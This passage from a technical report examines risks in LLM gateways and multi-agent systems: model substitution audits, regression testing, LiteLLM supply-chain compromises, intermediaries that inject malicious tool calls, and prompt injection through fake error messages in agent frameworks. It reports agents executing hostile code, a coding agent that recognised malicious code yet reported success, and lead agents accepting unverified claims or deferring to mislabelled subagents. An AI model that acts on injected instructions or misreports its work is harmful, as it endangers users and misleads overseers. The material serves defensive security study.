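They tested eight models from each of the three, for a total of 24 endpoints. To identify the model behind each endpoint, they used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends chosen questions and compares the replies with those of known models. At 11 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Three more matched the advertised model but differed from it more than expected.

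Fingerprinting can be wrong. On a small set of endpoints whose models the researchers knew, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% error rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so false alarms probably don't explain all 11 failures. The tool's identification of the replacement model is less convincing. It matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but they scored only 2 to 8 points below GPT-5 on a difficult maths competition, and a model that small would be unlikely to come so close.

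Four of the 11 failures matched a newer or more capable model related to the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller trying to cut costs would have little reason to make that swap. The matches could be fingerprinting errors, or the sellers may have supplied whatever model they had available.

The largest fall in accuracy came from endpoints that the fingerprint check identified as the right model. On MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's official service and about 37% through all three resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have disabled or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The three scores were so similar that the resellers may also have shared a supplier or a faulty setting.

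Safety results also changed. With one jailbreak, the official Gemini model's answers averaged a harmfulness score of 0.90, compared with about 0.67 to 0.68 through the resellers. A company that tested safety through one of these resellers would have underestimated the official model's risk. Price did not predict how far accuracy fell.

### How substitution audits work

An auditor compares replies from a suspect endpoint with replies from a trusted copy of the advertised model. Models usually choose words with some randomness, so different replies to the same prompt prove little. The auditor has to test whether the two sets of replies differ more than chance would explain.

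Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined several ways to do this. One, called model equality testing, scores the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates a distance:

*distance² = average similarity within the trusted replies + average similarity within the suspect replies − 2 × average similarity between the two sets*

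The auditor then shuffles the replies between the two sets many times, recalculating the distance after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the endpoints differ.

For a prompt with a one-token answer, the trusted model might answer "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while a substitute gives each answer 50% of the time. Two replies from the trusted model then match 68% of the time, two from the substitute match 50% of the time, and one from each match 50% of the time. The squared distance is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

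If the seller uses the substitute for only a fifth of requests, the suspect endpoint answers "yes" 74% of the time, and the squared distance falls to 0.0072, one twenty-fifth of its earlier value. A seller who mixes in some answers from the substitute is therefore much harder to catch than one who replaces the model completely. Cai and colleagues tested this with a large Llama model and found that when a fifth of the replies came from a compressed version, the test detected the substitution no more often than its 5% false alarm rate.

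They identified weaknesses in the other methods too:

| Method | What the auditor compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The style of the replies | About 50% accurate, no better than chance, at telling a compressed model from the original |
| Identity questions | The model's stated name and the advertised one | A hidden instruction can change the answer, and models rarely know their own size |
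| Benchmark | Test scores | Compression barely changes many scores, and a seller can send familiar questions to the real model |
| Log probabilities | The probability assigned to each token | Requires a trusted copy of the model, and many providers don't return enough data |
| Trusted hardware | A certificate from the processor showing what it is running | The provider has to install it and offer the certificates |

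Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest software method, but small differences between chips and serving software can affect them. Trusted hardware offers firmer evidence, and in a test with 64 simultaneous requests it reduced tokens processed per second by less than 3%. However, the customer has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and the hardware's certificate would not show that the model's answers were good enough for the job.

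Most companies have an easier problem than an auditor facing a dishonest seller, because nobody is trying to hide a pool refresh, and a routing bug affects test requests as well as ordinary ones. A company can often detect these changes by asking the same questions before and after.

### Building a regression test

A regression test checks whether something that used to work still does. For a platform with several models, it starts with a fixed set of prompts from the company's own traffic, each with a rule for deciding whether the answer passes. The set should include requests the platform must refuse, tasks that need tools, and very long inputs. Keeping the prompts private makes it harder for a dishonest seller to recognise them.

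The company should run the same prompts directly on one named model, pinned to a fixed version if the provider offers one. If the platform's score falls and the pinned model's doesn't, the cause is probably in the pool or the router. If both fall, the provider may have a fault, or something in the test may have changed, such as the model that grades the answers.

For each answer, testers should record the model that produced it, the settings, the time and any failover. The company can then tell whether the router is making different choices or the same model is giving different answers. Microsoft's *How to run evals for the model router* (2026) describes a free tool that does part of this work. The tool records the model behind each answer, compares the router with a baseline model on quality, cost and speed, and can compare two runs. A company would need to add its own safety tests.

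The platform may score unusually high or low on a single run by chance, so the company should repeat each prompt several times and average the results. But five answers to each of 400 prompts still cover only 400 tasks, and treating them as 2,000 independent results will make the estimate look more precise than it is.

Tests need to run regularly because the old pool may be gone by the time anyone notices a change. An alert for any new model name in the logs would catch many refreshes, but it would have missed Anthropic's misrouting. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend sending a small set of test queries daily or every few thousand requests, which would also help catch such faults.

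Failover needs its own test. On a gateway it controls, a company can block the usual model and check that the request goes to an approved replacement, that the replacement still refuses the requests it should, and that the log records which model answered. The company should also block the usual model halfway through an agent's task. With Microsoft's router, the customer can simulate an outage by removing the usual model from the subset the router can choose from, though this doesn't test how quickly the router detects a real failure.

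### A comparison before and after a refresh

Suppose the shop runs 400 prompts through its refund assistant, each once before a pool refresh and once after to keep the arithmetic simple. The assistant passes 368 the first time (92%) and 352 the second (88%).

| | Passed after | Failed after |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 340 | 28 |
| Failed before | 12 | 20 |

The score fell by 16 prompts, or 4 percentage points. Only the prompts whose result changed reveal a difference: b = 28 got worse and c = 12 got better. With n = 400 prompts, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the estimated change, is:

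*√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(40 − 256 ÷ 400) ÷ 400 = 0.0157*

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from a fall of 7.1 points to a fall of 0.9. If the shop had treated the runs as two separate samples, the interval would have run from a fall of 8.1 points to a rise of 0.1. Using the same prompts both times makes the test more sensitive.

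The pinned model passes 360 prompts in each run, with five prompts changing from pass to fail and five from fail to pass. Subtracting its net change of zero leaves the estimated fall at 4 points. If the two changes are independent, the interval widens slightly, to between 0.6 and 7.4 points. The refresh is therefore a likely cause of the fall, although the size of its effect is still uncertain.

The log then shows that 120 of the prompts went to a newly added model in the second run. Of these, 20 got worse and 6 got better, a net fall of 11.7 points. Among the other 280, 8 got worse and 6 got better, a net fall of 0.7 points. The new model is the most likely cause, and the shop can try removing it.

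On Microsoft's router, the shop would do this by choosing a subset without the new model, then waiting for the change to take effect. It could not bring back a retired model this way, so the 120 prompts might go to models that had never handled them. The shop would have to run the whole test again on this third pool. A safer plan is to keep a tested subset ready, along with a second seller or a directly deployed model in case the router itself fails. The shop would also practise switching to these backups before a refresh causes trouble.

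## The gateway as a holder of keys and a reader of traffic

Every request and reply passes through the gateway, whichever model answers. Someone who takes over the gateway can use the company's accounts with every provider, read what its staff and customers write, and change the answers they receive.

### Two encrypted connections

An application normally connects to the gateway over TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. The gateway decrypts the request, processes it and sends it to the provider over a second TLS connection. Someone who taps either connection learns little, but the gateway itself has the prompt, the answer and every tool call as readable text.

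*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a gateway's reading of traffic as intended behaviour. A guardrail has to read text to find a card number in it, and a learned router has to read a question to score it.

The application also can't verify that a reply is the one the provider sent. A changed reply in a chat may mislead someone, but in an agent the reply may contain a tool call that software carries out at once, so changing one number could turn a $20 refund into a $2,000 one. Stricter checks on the connection don't help, because they only confirm that the application has reached the right gateway.

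The gateway also stores keys. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (2026) lists what an intruder can take from the open-source gateway LiteLLM: the administrator's master key, the database password, credentials for agents and tools, and the key for every configured provider. Provider keys in the configuration file are in plain text. Those in the database are encrypted, but the decryption key is on the same machine. Encryption therefore protects these keys if someone steals a copy of the database, but not if an intruder controls the gateway.

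Secrets can end up in logs too. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that when a customer's own safety guardrail returned the whole request in its result, the gateway logged all of it, including the credential the caller had used to sign in. Administrators who could view the spending logs could read the credential, as could anyone with access to the monitoring system.

### The malicious packages of March 24

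On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index most Python programmers install packages from. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process. An attacker had stolen a credential from the Trivy project in late February. Trivy's developers discovered the theft but did not replace all their credentials at once. On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used some that still worked to put malicious code into Trivy. Scanners need broad access to the systems they check, so the altered one could collect the credentials that LiteLLM used to publish releases.

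The first malicious version ran its code when the gateway started. The second, uploaded 13 minutes later, ran whenever Python started, even for an unrelated program. Both searched for more than 50 kinds of secret and sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. A researcher found the code by accident while testing a code-editor plugin that had installed LiteLLM as a component. A bug in the malware was crashing machines, and without that bug the theft might have continued for days or weeks.

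Reports differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* at least two hours, and Trend Micro about three. At Trend Micro's figure of 3.4 million downloads a day, LiteLLM would average about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 425,000 in three hours, including some downloads of safe versions. A company deciding which machines to check should use the longest window. LiteLLM's instructions cover installations from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours.

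The numbers of victims are hard to compare because they count different things:

- Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains.
- OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, gives more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines.
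- TechRadar's *Top LLM PyPl package compromised to steal user details* puts the number of infected devices in the hundreds of thousands.

Hudson Rock's count has the firmest basis because it comes from the stolen data. It shows which companies the data related to, but not how many of them lost a working provider key.

### Two flaws that any account could exploit

On October 13, the security company Check Point published details of two flaws in LiteLLM, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In the first, CVE-2026-35029, the gateway did not check whether a caller was an administrator before letting them change its running configuration. Someone with an ordinary account could use this to make the gateway run their own code. In the second, CVE-2026-59823, someone with an ordinary account could redirect the gateway's outgoing requests to another server, exposing the provider keys.

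LiteLLM had fixed the first flaw in version 1.83.0, released at the end of March. It fixed the second in version 1.83.9 on April 17, according to Blake Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026). By October, only companies that had gone about six months without updating were still exposed to both.

When LiteLLM first disclosed CVE-2026-35029, it stressed that an attacker needed a valid gateway key. Check Point's head of research for agent security warned that anyone with an account could take over. Both are right, but the warning matters more in a large company. On a platform with 12,000 developers, like PayPal's, an attacker would need only one developer's key.

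A broader version of the second flaw followed in August. According to Crosley, the gateway checked requests against a list of forbidden settings, but the list was incomplete and the check missed settings nested inside others. Any user could therefore make the gateway send provider keys to a server they controlled. A list of permitted settings would have been safer, because the gateway would refuse any setting not on it.

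Workflow tools such as n8n pose a related risk because they let users write short expressions, for example to pick a date out of an email, which the server runs as code. If the sandbox that confines this code fails, anyone who can edit a workflow may be able to run programs on a machine that holds the company's credentials. Evaluating expressions in a separate process with no credentials or network access is safer.

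### The release of October 21

Eight days after Check Point's post, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM. The company behind LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company signed its software images and published through a PyPI system that uses short-lived credentials instead of a stored password. Only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, could publish a release.

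The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's analysis of what went wrong. On May 27, a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental agent platform went into a public code repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On October 10, 136 days later, an attacker used it to enter the platform and extract a GitHub token.

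The platform used that token to propose code changes, but the token belonged to the organisation's owner and gave full control of every repository. The attacker used that token to steal similar tokens from two engineers. Earlier in the week of the release, LiteLLM had relaxed its publishing rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM's own systems then built, signed and published the malicious version.

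The compromised LiteLLM release stayed on PyPI for less than two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Help Net Security gives LiteLLM's usual rate as 23 million downloads a week, which would be about 235,000 in that time. On that rough estimate, four in five downloads were of other versions, probably in many cases because someone had specified an older one. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

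In both March and October, the attackers used credentials from systems whose owners already knew about a leak. A company that runs a gateway should therefore practise replacing every key it holds, and then check that the old ones no longer work.

### Intermediaries that steal or alter

A dishonest intermediary can do all this without breaking in, because its customers send it their traffic. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid intermediaries bought through online marketplaces and 400 free ones collected from public communities. They opened an account with each, ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, carried out every tool call that came back, and watched for harmful effects. They also planted Amazon cloud credentials in the traffic and checked whether anyone used them.

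| Behaviour | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

The sample of 28 paid intermediaries is too small to show that paying makes customers safer. If paid intermediaries misused credentials at the same rate as free ones, about 4%, a sample of that size would still have about a 30% chance of containing no cases.

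Two of the nine that injected code tried to hide it. One injected nothing during the first 50 requests. The other injected code only when the agent appeared to be running without human approval on a project in the programming languages Rust or Go. Both would have passed a short test, and others may have had triggers that the researchers never set off.

These rates don't apply to enterprise gateways. The sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free services used one of two open-source templates. The researchers left out enterprise and invitation-only services and did not test LiteLLM or OpenRouter. A company that runs its own gateway also doesn't have to trust an outside operator, so its main risks are its own staff and the gateway's software.

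The study still matters to such a company because an employee can connect a coding tool to a cheap intermediary by changing one setting. That intermediary may buy from another, which buys from a third, and the customer sees only the first. The researchers set up poorly secured intermediaries as decoys, and other operators began sending customers' traffic through them. The decoys received 99 credentials from 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran tool calls without asking anyone for approval.

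### What altered replies do to coding agents

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after an intermediary changes a reply. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each to run hostile code, add bugs, steal private data and install bad packages. They then recorded agents working on three real programming tasks and replayed the recordings with one reply altered in each run, for a total of 1,200 runs per combination of agent and method.

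The researchers altered replies in four ways. The crudest replaced the whole reply with the malicious call, and another added the call to the genuine reply. A third also rewrote the explanation so that the call seemed to belong. In the most elaborate, a model wrote an entirely new reply so that the call did not look inserted.

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls, whichever method the researchers used, even under stricter permission settings. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it relies only on an instruction to the model, so a call added after the model has replied can still run. Some agents send risky actions to a model for review, but the request goes through the same intermediary, which can alter the verdict.

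The researchers then added two defences to Claude Code. An allowlist blocked calls that used web domains or packages the company had not approved. Separately, a reviewing model, reached through a direct connection to its provider, judged each call. The table shows the share of malicious calls that each defence blocked. It includes two of the four reviewers tested.

| Alteration | Allowlist | Qwen3.6-Plus as reviewer | Kimi-2.7 Code as reviewer |
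|---|---|---|---|
| Reply replaced | 35% | 64% | 50% |
| Call added | 44% | 51% | 40% |
| Explanation rewritten to match | 31% | 52% | 43% |
| Whole reply regenerated | 31% | 51% | 44% |

Against the two subtler alterations, Kimi blocked more harmless calls than malicious ones. Qwen blocked far fewer harmless calls but let about half of the malicious ones through.

Liu, Shou and colleagues reported a much better result for an allowlist, which blocked every malicious call in their main test and 1% of harmless ones. All of their malicious calls fetched something from an unapproved domain or installed an unapproved package, which is what the allowlist checks for. About three in ten of the calls written by Fu and colleagues created or edited files instead. Even in the more favourable study, an attacker who knew about the allowlist got past it every time.

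Checking whether the agent finished its task would not reveal the attack. When Fu and colleagues compared four models behind Claude Code, the altered replies lowered task success by only 1 to 7 percentage points. The agent usually both finished the programming job and carried out the malicious action.

### Narrower rights and shorter-lived keys

Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its job requires. In October, a token limited to proposing changes in one repository would not have given the attacker direct access to the release process. The equivalent on a gateway is a separate provider key for each application or business unit, with a spending limit and access only to the models that application or unit uses. A thief who obtains one key gets only that key's access, but an intruder with full control of the gateway still gets every key.

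Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them. A one-hour credential would have been useless to the October attacker after four and a half hours, and the key that leaked in May would have expired long before anyone used it. But short-lived keys do little against an intruder who is still inside the gateway and can request new ones. The March malware installed a backdoor that checked for new instructions about every 50 minutes. The October attacker also bypassed LiteLLM's short-lived publishing credentials by taking over the process that requests them.

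A firewall can also block all outgoing connections from a gateway except those to its providers and the few internal systems it needs. This would have stopped a gateway from sending stolen keys to the lookalike address in March or, through the redirection flaws, to an attacker's server. It does not protect developers' laptops, which need to reach far more of the internet.

### Pinned packages and signatures

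Pinning means specifying an exact version of a package instead of taking the newest. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, was not affected by the March attack because the developers had pinned its components. In October, attackers altered the images too. Companies that had pinned an earlier version were safe, but those whose systems fetched the image labelled "latest" or "main-stable" could have received the malicious one.

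A company could also wait a few days before installing any new release, since both sets of malicious packages were gone within hours. But that would also delay security fixes, and a company that pinned a version in early April and forgot about it would still have had the redirection flaw in October. To limit this risk, the company can delay only routine updates and review urgent fixes faster.

Checking a signature would not have helped in October, because LiteLLM's own systems had signed the malicious version. But the build records named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", with a hyphen that the genuine "BerriAI/litellm" lacks, so an automatic check of the source's exact name could have rejected the image.

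### Signed replies and attested hardware

Liu, Shou and colleagues propose that providers sign their replies. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool being called, the exact inputs to that tool, and a random number supplied by the application to prevent anyone from reusing an old reply. The application would check the signature before acting, which would expose an altered tool call and make undisclosed model substitution harder. The researchers knew of no major provider that offered such signatures for tool calls.

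Signatures would not stop an intermediary from reading everything. They would also complicate legitimate changes. If PayPal's gateway restored a real card number in a reply, for example, the provider's signature would no longer be valid. The gateway would have to check the signature before making the change, and the application would again have to trust the gateway.

Xie and colleagues propose moving the readable text into an enclave, a part of the processor that isolates a program even from the machine's operator. The hardware produces a signed certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the exact program in the enclave. Software on the user's side checks the certificate before sending any text. The rest of the gateway still handles permissions and billing and chooses the provider account, but it has access only to encrypted text and usage figures.

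The researchers built this system, called AEGIS. It blocked all four kinds of attack they tried, each of which worked on an ordinary gateway. It added about 6 milliseconds per request. The code that handles the readable text is 851 lines, few enough for someone to inspect. In a small trial, the researchers planted ten faults in the code. One coding agent found eight of them, and another found all ten.

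The design has several limits:

- It assumes that the hardware is sound and the provider honest, and excludes attacks that infer secrets from the processor's physical behaviour.
- The gateway's operator can still learn the length and timing of each request, the caller and the provider.
- An attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is safe, so someone still has to inspect the code.

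A more basic difficulty for enterprise platforms is that AEGIS passes text through unchanged, while companies often install a gateway to filter, mask or route that text. Those functions would have to go inside the enclave, and the code that needs inspection would grow well beyond 851 lines. AEGIS suits a coding agent that needs a plain connection to several providers. For a platform with content filters, it may be more practical to protect only the part that handles the most sensitive requests.

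### Planted credentials and limited accounts

A company can use planted credentials on its own gateway. These look real but open nothing valuable, and no legitimate program uses them, so any attempt to use one is a warning. The tester should put a different credential in each place so that an alert shows where the leak occurred.

| Where the tester plants it | What a later use or sighting suggests |
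|---|---|
| In a prompt or a tool's result | Someone on the route to the model is collecting secrets |
| Among the gateway's keys, for a provider the company does not use | Someone has read the stored keys |
| On the gateway's machine, as a cloud credential | Software on that machine is stealing secrets |
| In the credential an application signs in with | If it appears in a log, the gateway is recording credentials |

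For the last test, the tester has to search the logs, monitoring system and error reports rather than rely on an alert. The test would have caught the March logging bug if the tester also had the custom guardrail switched on.

If nobody uses a planted credential, that is only weak evidence that the gateway is safe. A thief may keep the credential for later or recognise it as bait, and a dishonest intermediary may wait until its fifty-first request before misbehaving. The company should leave the credentials in place and keep monitoring them after the test ends.

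Planted credentials also can't reveal altered replies. If the company runs the gateway itself, the tester can set up a fake provider that always returns the same reply, including a tool call, and check that the reply reaches the application unchanged. The tester should switch off any filters meant to change replies, and should repeat the test with long conversations and different kinds of tools. An outside intermediary won't normally accept a fake provider, so the company can't test it this way.

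Check Point recommends confirming that limited roles actually restrict users. The tester creates an account with the fewest rights the gateway offers and uses it to try every administrative function. The gateway should refuse each attempt, and the tester should check that nothing has changed, because software sometimes makes a change before it returns an error. The tester can also use this account to check whether the gateway will contact an unapproved server. This test uses a server the company controls and a fake provider key, so that a failure does not expose a real key.

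If a gateway has 60 administrative functions and four limited roles, trying every function with every role takes 240 attempts, few enough to automate and repeat after every upgrade. Even one success is a serious finding, because an attacker needs only one way in.

### Shared caches

A gateway can save money by caching answers and reusing them when the same question arrives again. This is safe for a question such as "What are your opening hours?" but dangerous when the right answer depends on who is asking. If two customers type "Where is my order?" and the gateway matches only the text, the second may receive the first one's delivery address. Some caches also reuse answers to similar questions, so a request about order 1842 may get the answer for order 1841.

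OSV's *PYSEC-2026-390* (2026) describes a flaw in how LiteLLM cached users' identities. When a company used an optional sign-in method, the gateway stored each user's details under the first 20 characters of their sign-in token. Tokens made with the same signing method all begin with the same 20 characters, so the gateway could mistake one user for another. The flaw received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, although the sign-in method was off by default.

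An answer cache can fail in the same way if its label for each entry leaves out something that affects the answer. The label should include the user or group, their permissions, the application's instructions, the model and the version of any documents consulted. Keeping separate entries for each user is safest, but it saves less money because users can't share answers.

To test a cache, the tester plants a different fact in each of two accounts, such as an invented delivery address. Both accounts then ask the same question, followed by slightly reworded versions, and the test is repeated with the other account asking first. Neither should receive the other's address. The tester should also remove one account's access to a document and ask about it again, because the cache may still hold an answer from before the change. The gateway's logs should show that the cache was in use, because the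 test will always pass if every question goes to the model.

### One gateway or many connections

PayPal's engineers argue that a gateway stops provider keys from spreading through the company and gives it one place to revoke them. The company can also cut off one application without disturbing the rest. LiteLLM similarly argues, in support of its own product, that a single control system keeps each request's permissions, spending and records tied to the right person.

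A single failure at the gateway can expose everything. Suppose a company has 50 applications, each with its own provider keys and a 2% chance of a break-in each year. With direct connections, the company loses one application's keys a year on average and has a 64% chance of at least one break-in. If it moves all the keys to a gateway that also has a 2% chance of a break-in, the average loss is the same (0.02 × 50 = 1), but each year the company has a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of losing all 50 sets at once.

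On average, then, the gateway is safer only if it is less likely to be broken into than a typical application. Specialist staff can watch it closely, which lowers the risk, but it is also a more attractive target. The gateway would compare better if the applications had all shared the same provider keys, because a break-in at any one of them would have exposed the keys for all 50.

Ordinary bugs spread in the same way. In July 2026, a faulty LiteLLM update stopped Claude Code from reusing recently processed text when requests went through Amazon's cloud. Answers were still correct, but LiteLLM says daily spending rose two- to threefold for the teams that reported the problem. In September, another fault made one customer's gateways run out of memory during a provider failure, and thousands of requests failed. The memory had filled with records of the retries that were meant to get the customer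 through such failures.

A company can limit the damage by running several gateways. If five gateways serve ten applications each, a stolen administrator password exposes ten sets of keys instead of 50, provided the gateways don't share administrators or a database. Separate gateways give little protection against a malicious package if all five install the same update on the same day, so the company would need to update one first, ideally one that serves less sensitive applications, and wait before updating the others.

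## When agents delegate to other agents

A lead agent usually works from its subagents' reports, without seeing the documents, web pages or records they read. An attacker who can't reach the lead agent directly may therefore reach it through a subagent, and a subagent's mistakes can spread the same way.

### A refund split among agents

Suppose the shop replaces its refund assistant with a lead agent and three subagents. One reads customers' messages and attachments, one looks up orders and policies, and one issues refunds. When a customer reports a broken parcel, the lead agent splits the job and picks a subagent for each part, usually from a list of names and short descriptions. It writes the subagent's instructions and attaches some of the conversation, while the platform supplies tools and credentials. The subagent sends back a report, and the lead agent acts on it, for example by telling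 the refund agent to pay $20.

| Step | Where untrusted text can enter | What often goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Split the task | The customer's message | Whether the parts still add up to the original request |
| Pick a subagent | The subagent's displayed name and description | Whether the label matches the model and tools behind it |
| Pass on context and permissions | Earlier messages copied into the instructions | Whether limits, such as a maximum refund, are still there |
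| Receive a report | Anything the subagent read | Whether the facts in the report are true |
| Act | The report | Whether the action serves the original request |

Current models seldom fill these gaps unprompted. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had to work together. When agents delegated, they frequently dropped, narrowed or widened limits such as price ceilings and approval requirements. No agent in any run fetched a document or queried a source again to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent accepted website text quoted by another agent and, without opening any of the sites, reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions".

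Each agent in this study worked for a different person or organisation and had private files, so it could not always check a claim. Subagents inside one company usually have more in common. But many of the scenarios were cooperative, such as preparing a legal document or resolving a customer's ticket, and the agents did not recheck facts in those either.

### Hijacked delegation

A subagent's report contains results, such as the text of a file, and status information, such as an error message. The lead agent uses the status information to decide what to do next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this by planting content that looks like an error and implies a next step. The subagent passes the error on, and the lead agent asks a different agent, one that can run code, to take that step.

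Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that has legitimate authority and uses it for someone who has none, because the request seems to come from a trusted source. A lead agent can become a confused deputy when it trusts a subagent and the subagent's report contains an attacker's request.

The researchers tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents. They used AutoGen with three methods of choosing the next agent. In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a web page that led to a hostile program. The researchers tried two wordings of the request and three styles of error message, and ran each combination ten times. They altered the agent that ran code so that it recorded the attempt and stopped. The table shows how often the system tried to run the hostile program.

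| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, lead agent with a task ledger | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, lead agent without a ledger | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper summarises these results as averages of 45% to 64% for each system, although a simple mean of the AutoGen figures is 67% to 77%. The attack also worked when the agents took turns in a fixed order, so it doesn't depend on a lead agent choosing which agent to call.

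Tests of the individual models would have given little warning. The systems running GPT-4o never carried out the hostile action when the user asked for it directly. Three older styles of prompt injection, which give the agent an instruction instead of a false error, succeeded at most 1% of the time.

One agent's caution did not always protect the system. In several runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings in the code, but reported success to the lead agent, which then ordered it to run the code. In another run, the coding agent refused to write a malicious program, so the file-reading agent wrote one with a note not to run it, and a third agent ran it.

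The results show that safe models can form an unsafe system. But the models date from 2024, and the researchers left the frameworks close to their default settings, so the rates are weak evidence about a current platform.

### Later tests of injection

Newer models resist known attacks much better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) ran 949 tasks containing injected text on each of several models. None of the attacks succeeded against a system using GPT-5.5, even without an added defence. The paper warns against treating this as general resistance, because the benchmark contains a fixed set of attacks and a real attacker can adapt.

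People who can adapt their attacks still succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against agents built on 13 models. All 13 were vulnerable, with success rates of 0.5% to 8.5%. These rates are per attempt, so an attacker who can keep trying has a much better chance. The competition let attackers see the full conversation, which many real attackers can't do, and it tested agents working alone.

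When agents work together, an attack's success depends partly on where it enters the system. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested attacks on a system of six agents. They succeeded 43% of the time through tool results, 31% through messages between agents, 28% through manipulation of the lead agent's coordination, and 19% through the user's own input. The paper rates manipulation of the lead agent as the most damaging because it can spread one agent's compromise to the whole system. A company that tests only its chat window would therefore be testing the route with the lowest success rate. Even a system that resists every malicious instruction may accept a false record as true, as when forged documents misled Opus through Haiku.

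### Trust in a displayed model name

When a lead agent picks a subagent, it may see the name of the model behind it, so anyone who can edit that label may be able to influence who gets the work. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures this with TrustFork, a benchmark of 1,890 tasks based on 30 risky situations, such as a cleaning tool that secretly deletes too much. The lead agent can't change files itself and has to work through four subagents. One of them has a private goal that makes it risky, such as ignoring danger or following an attacker's plan, while the other three serve the user.

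Each subagent had a label that could give its model's name, its tier (top model or cheaper one) or whether it came from the same family as the lead agent. The researchers varied which of these the label gave and whether it was true, false or hidden from the lead agent. They tested 16 systems, each combining one of eight lead models with one of three agent programs. The table covers the eight systems that used the OpenCode program.

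| False label | What the researchers counted | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Lead agent obtained the risky subagent's answer | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Family | The risky answer governed what the system did | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Model name | Risky subagent received part of the work | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Tier | Lead agent called the risky subagent first | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| Tier | Risky subagent carried out the action | 14.6% | 18.5% |

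False labels affected whom the lead agent consulted much more than what the system finally did. Some of the effect could come from the models rather than the labels, because in the paired examples that the paper describes in detail, the set of models behind the labels changes along with the label.

The paper's headline figure is that the lead agent still took the risky subagent's advice, or let it act, in an average of 72% of cases across the 16 systems after another subagent had contradicted it. This average covers only runs with such a contradiction. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, less than 3% of the 27,826 valid runs. In many of the others, the lead agent never received any contrary evidence.

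This also explains how a system's results can look safe even when it handles warnings badly. Among the eight OpenCode systems, the one led by Kimi K2.6 had the second-lowest score for final harm, but it went along with the risky subagent in every run where another subagent had contradicted it. The OpenCode system that did this least often, led by GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48.6% of such runs.

In tests with one lead model, MiniMax M3, Mao and colleagues found that hiding the labels improved most measures. The score for missed risks fell by 6 to 9 points on a 100-point scale in all three agent programs, but final harm rose slightly in two of them. Proving that the labels were genuine increased final harm in all three. This makes sense because a certificate can prove which model a subagent uses but not that its advice is safe, and a genuine model can still work from a poisoned document.

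A platform that hides labels also gives up some of the savings from routing, since a lead agent can't reserve an expensive model for hard work if it can't identify which subagent uses one. Software outside the lead agent could choose the subagent instead, using the hidden labels.

### Agents that recruit each other at ServiceNow

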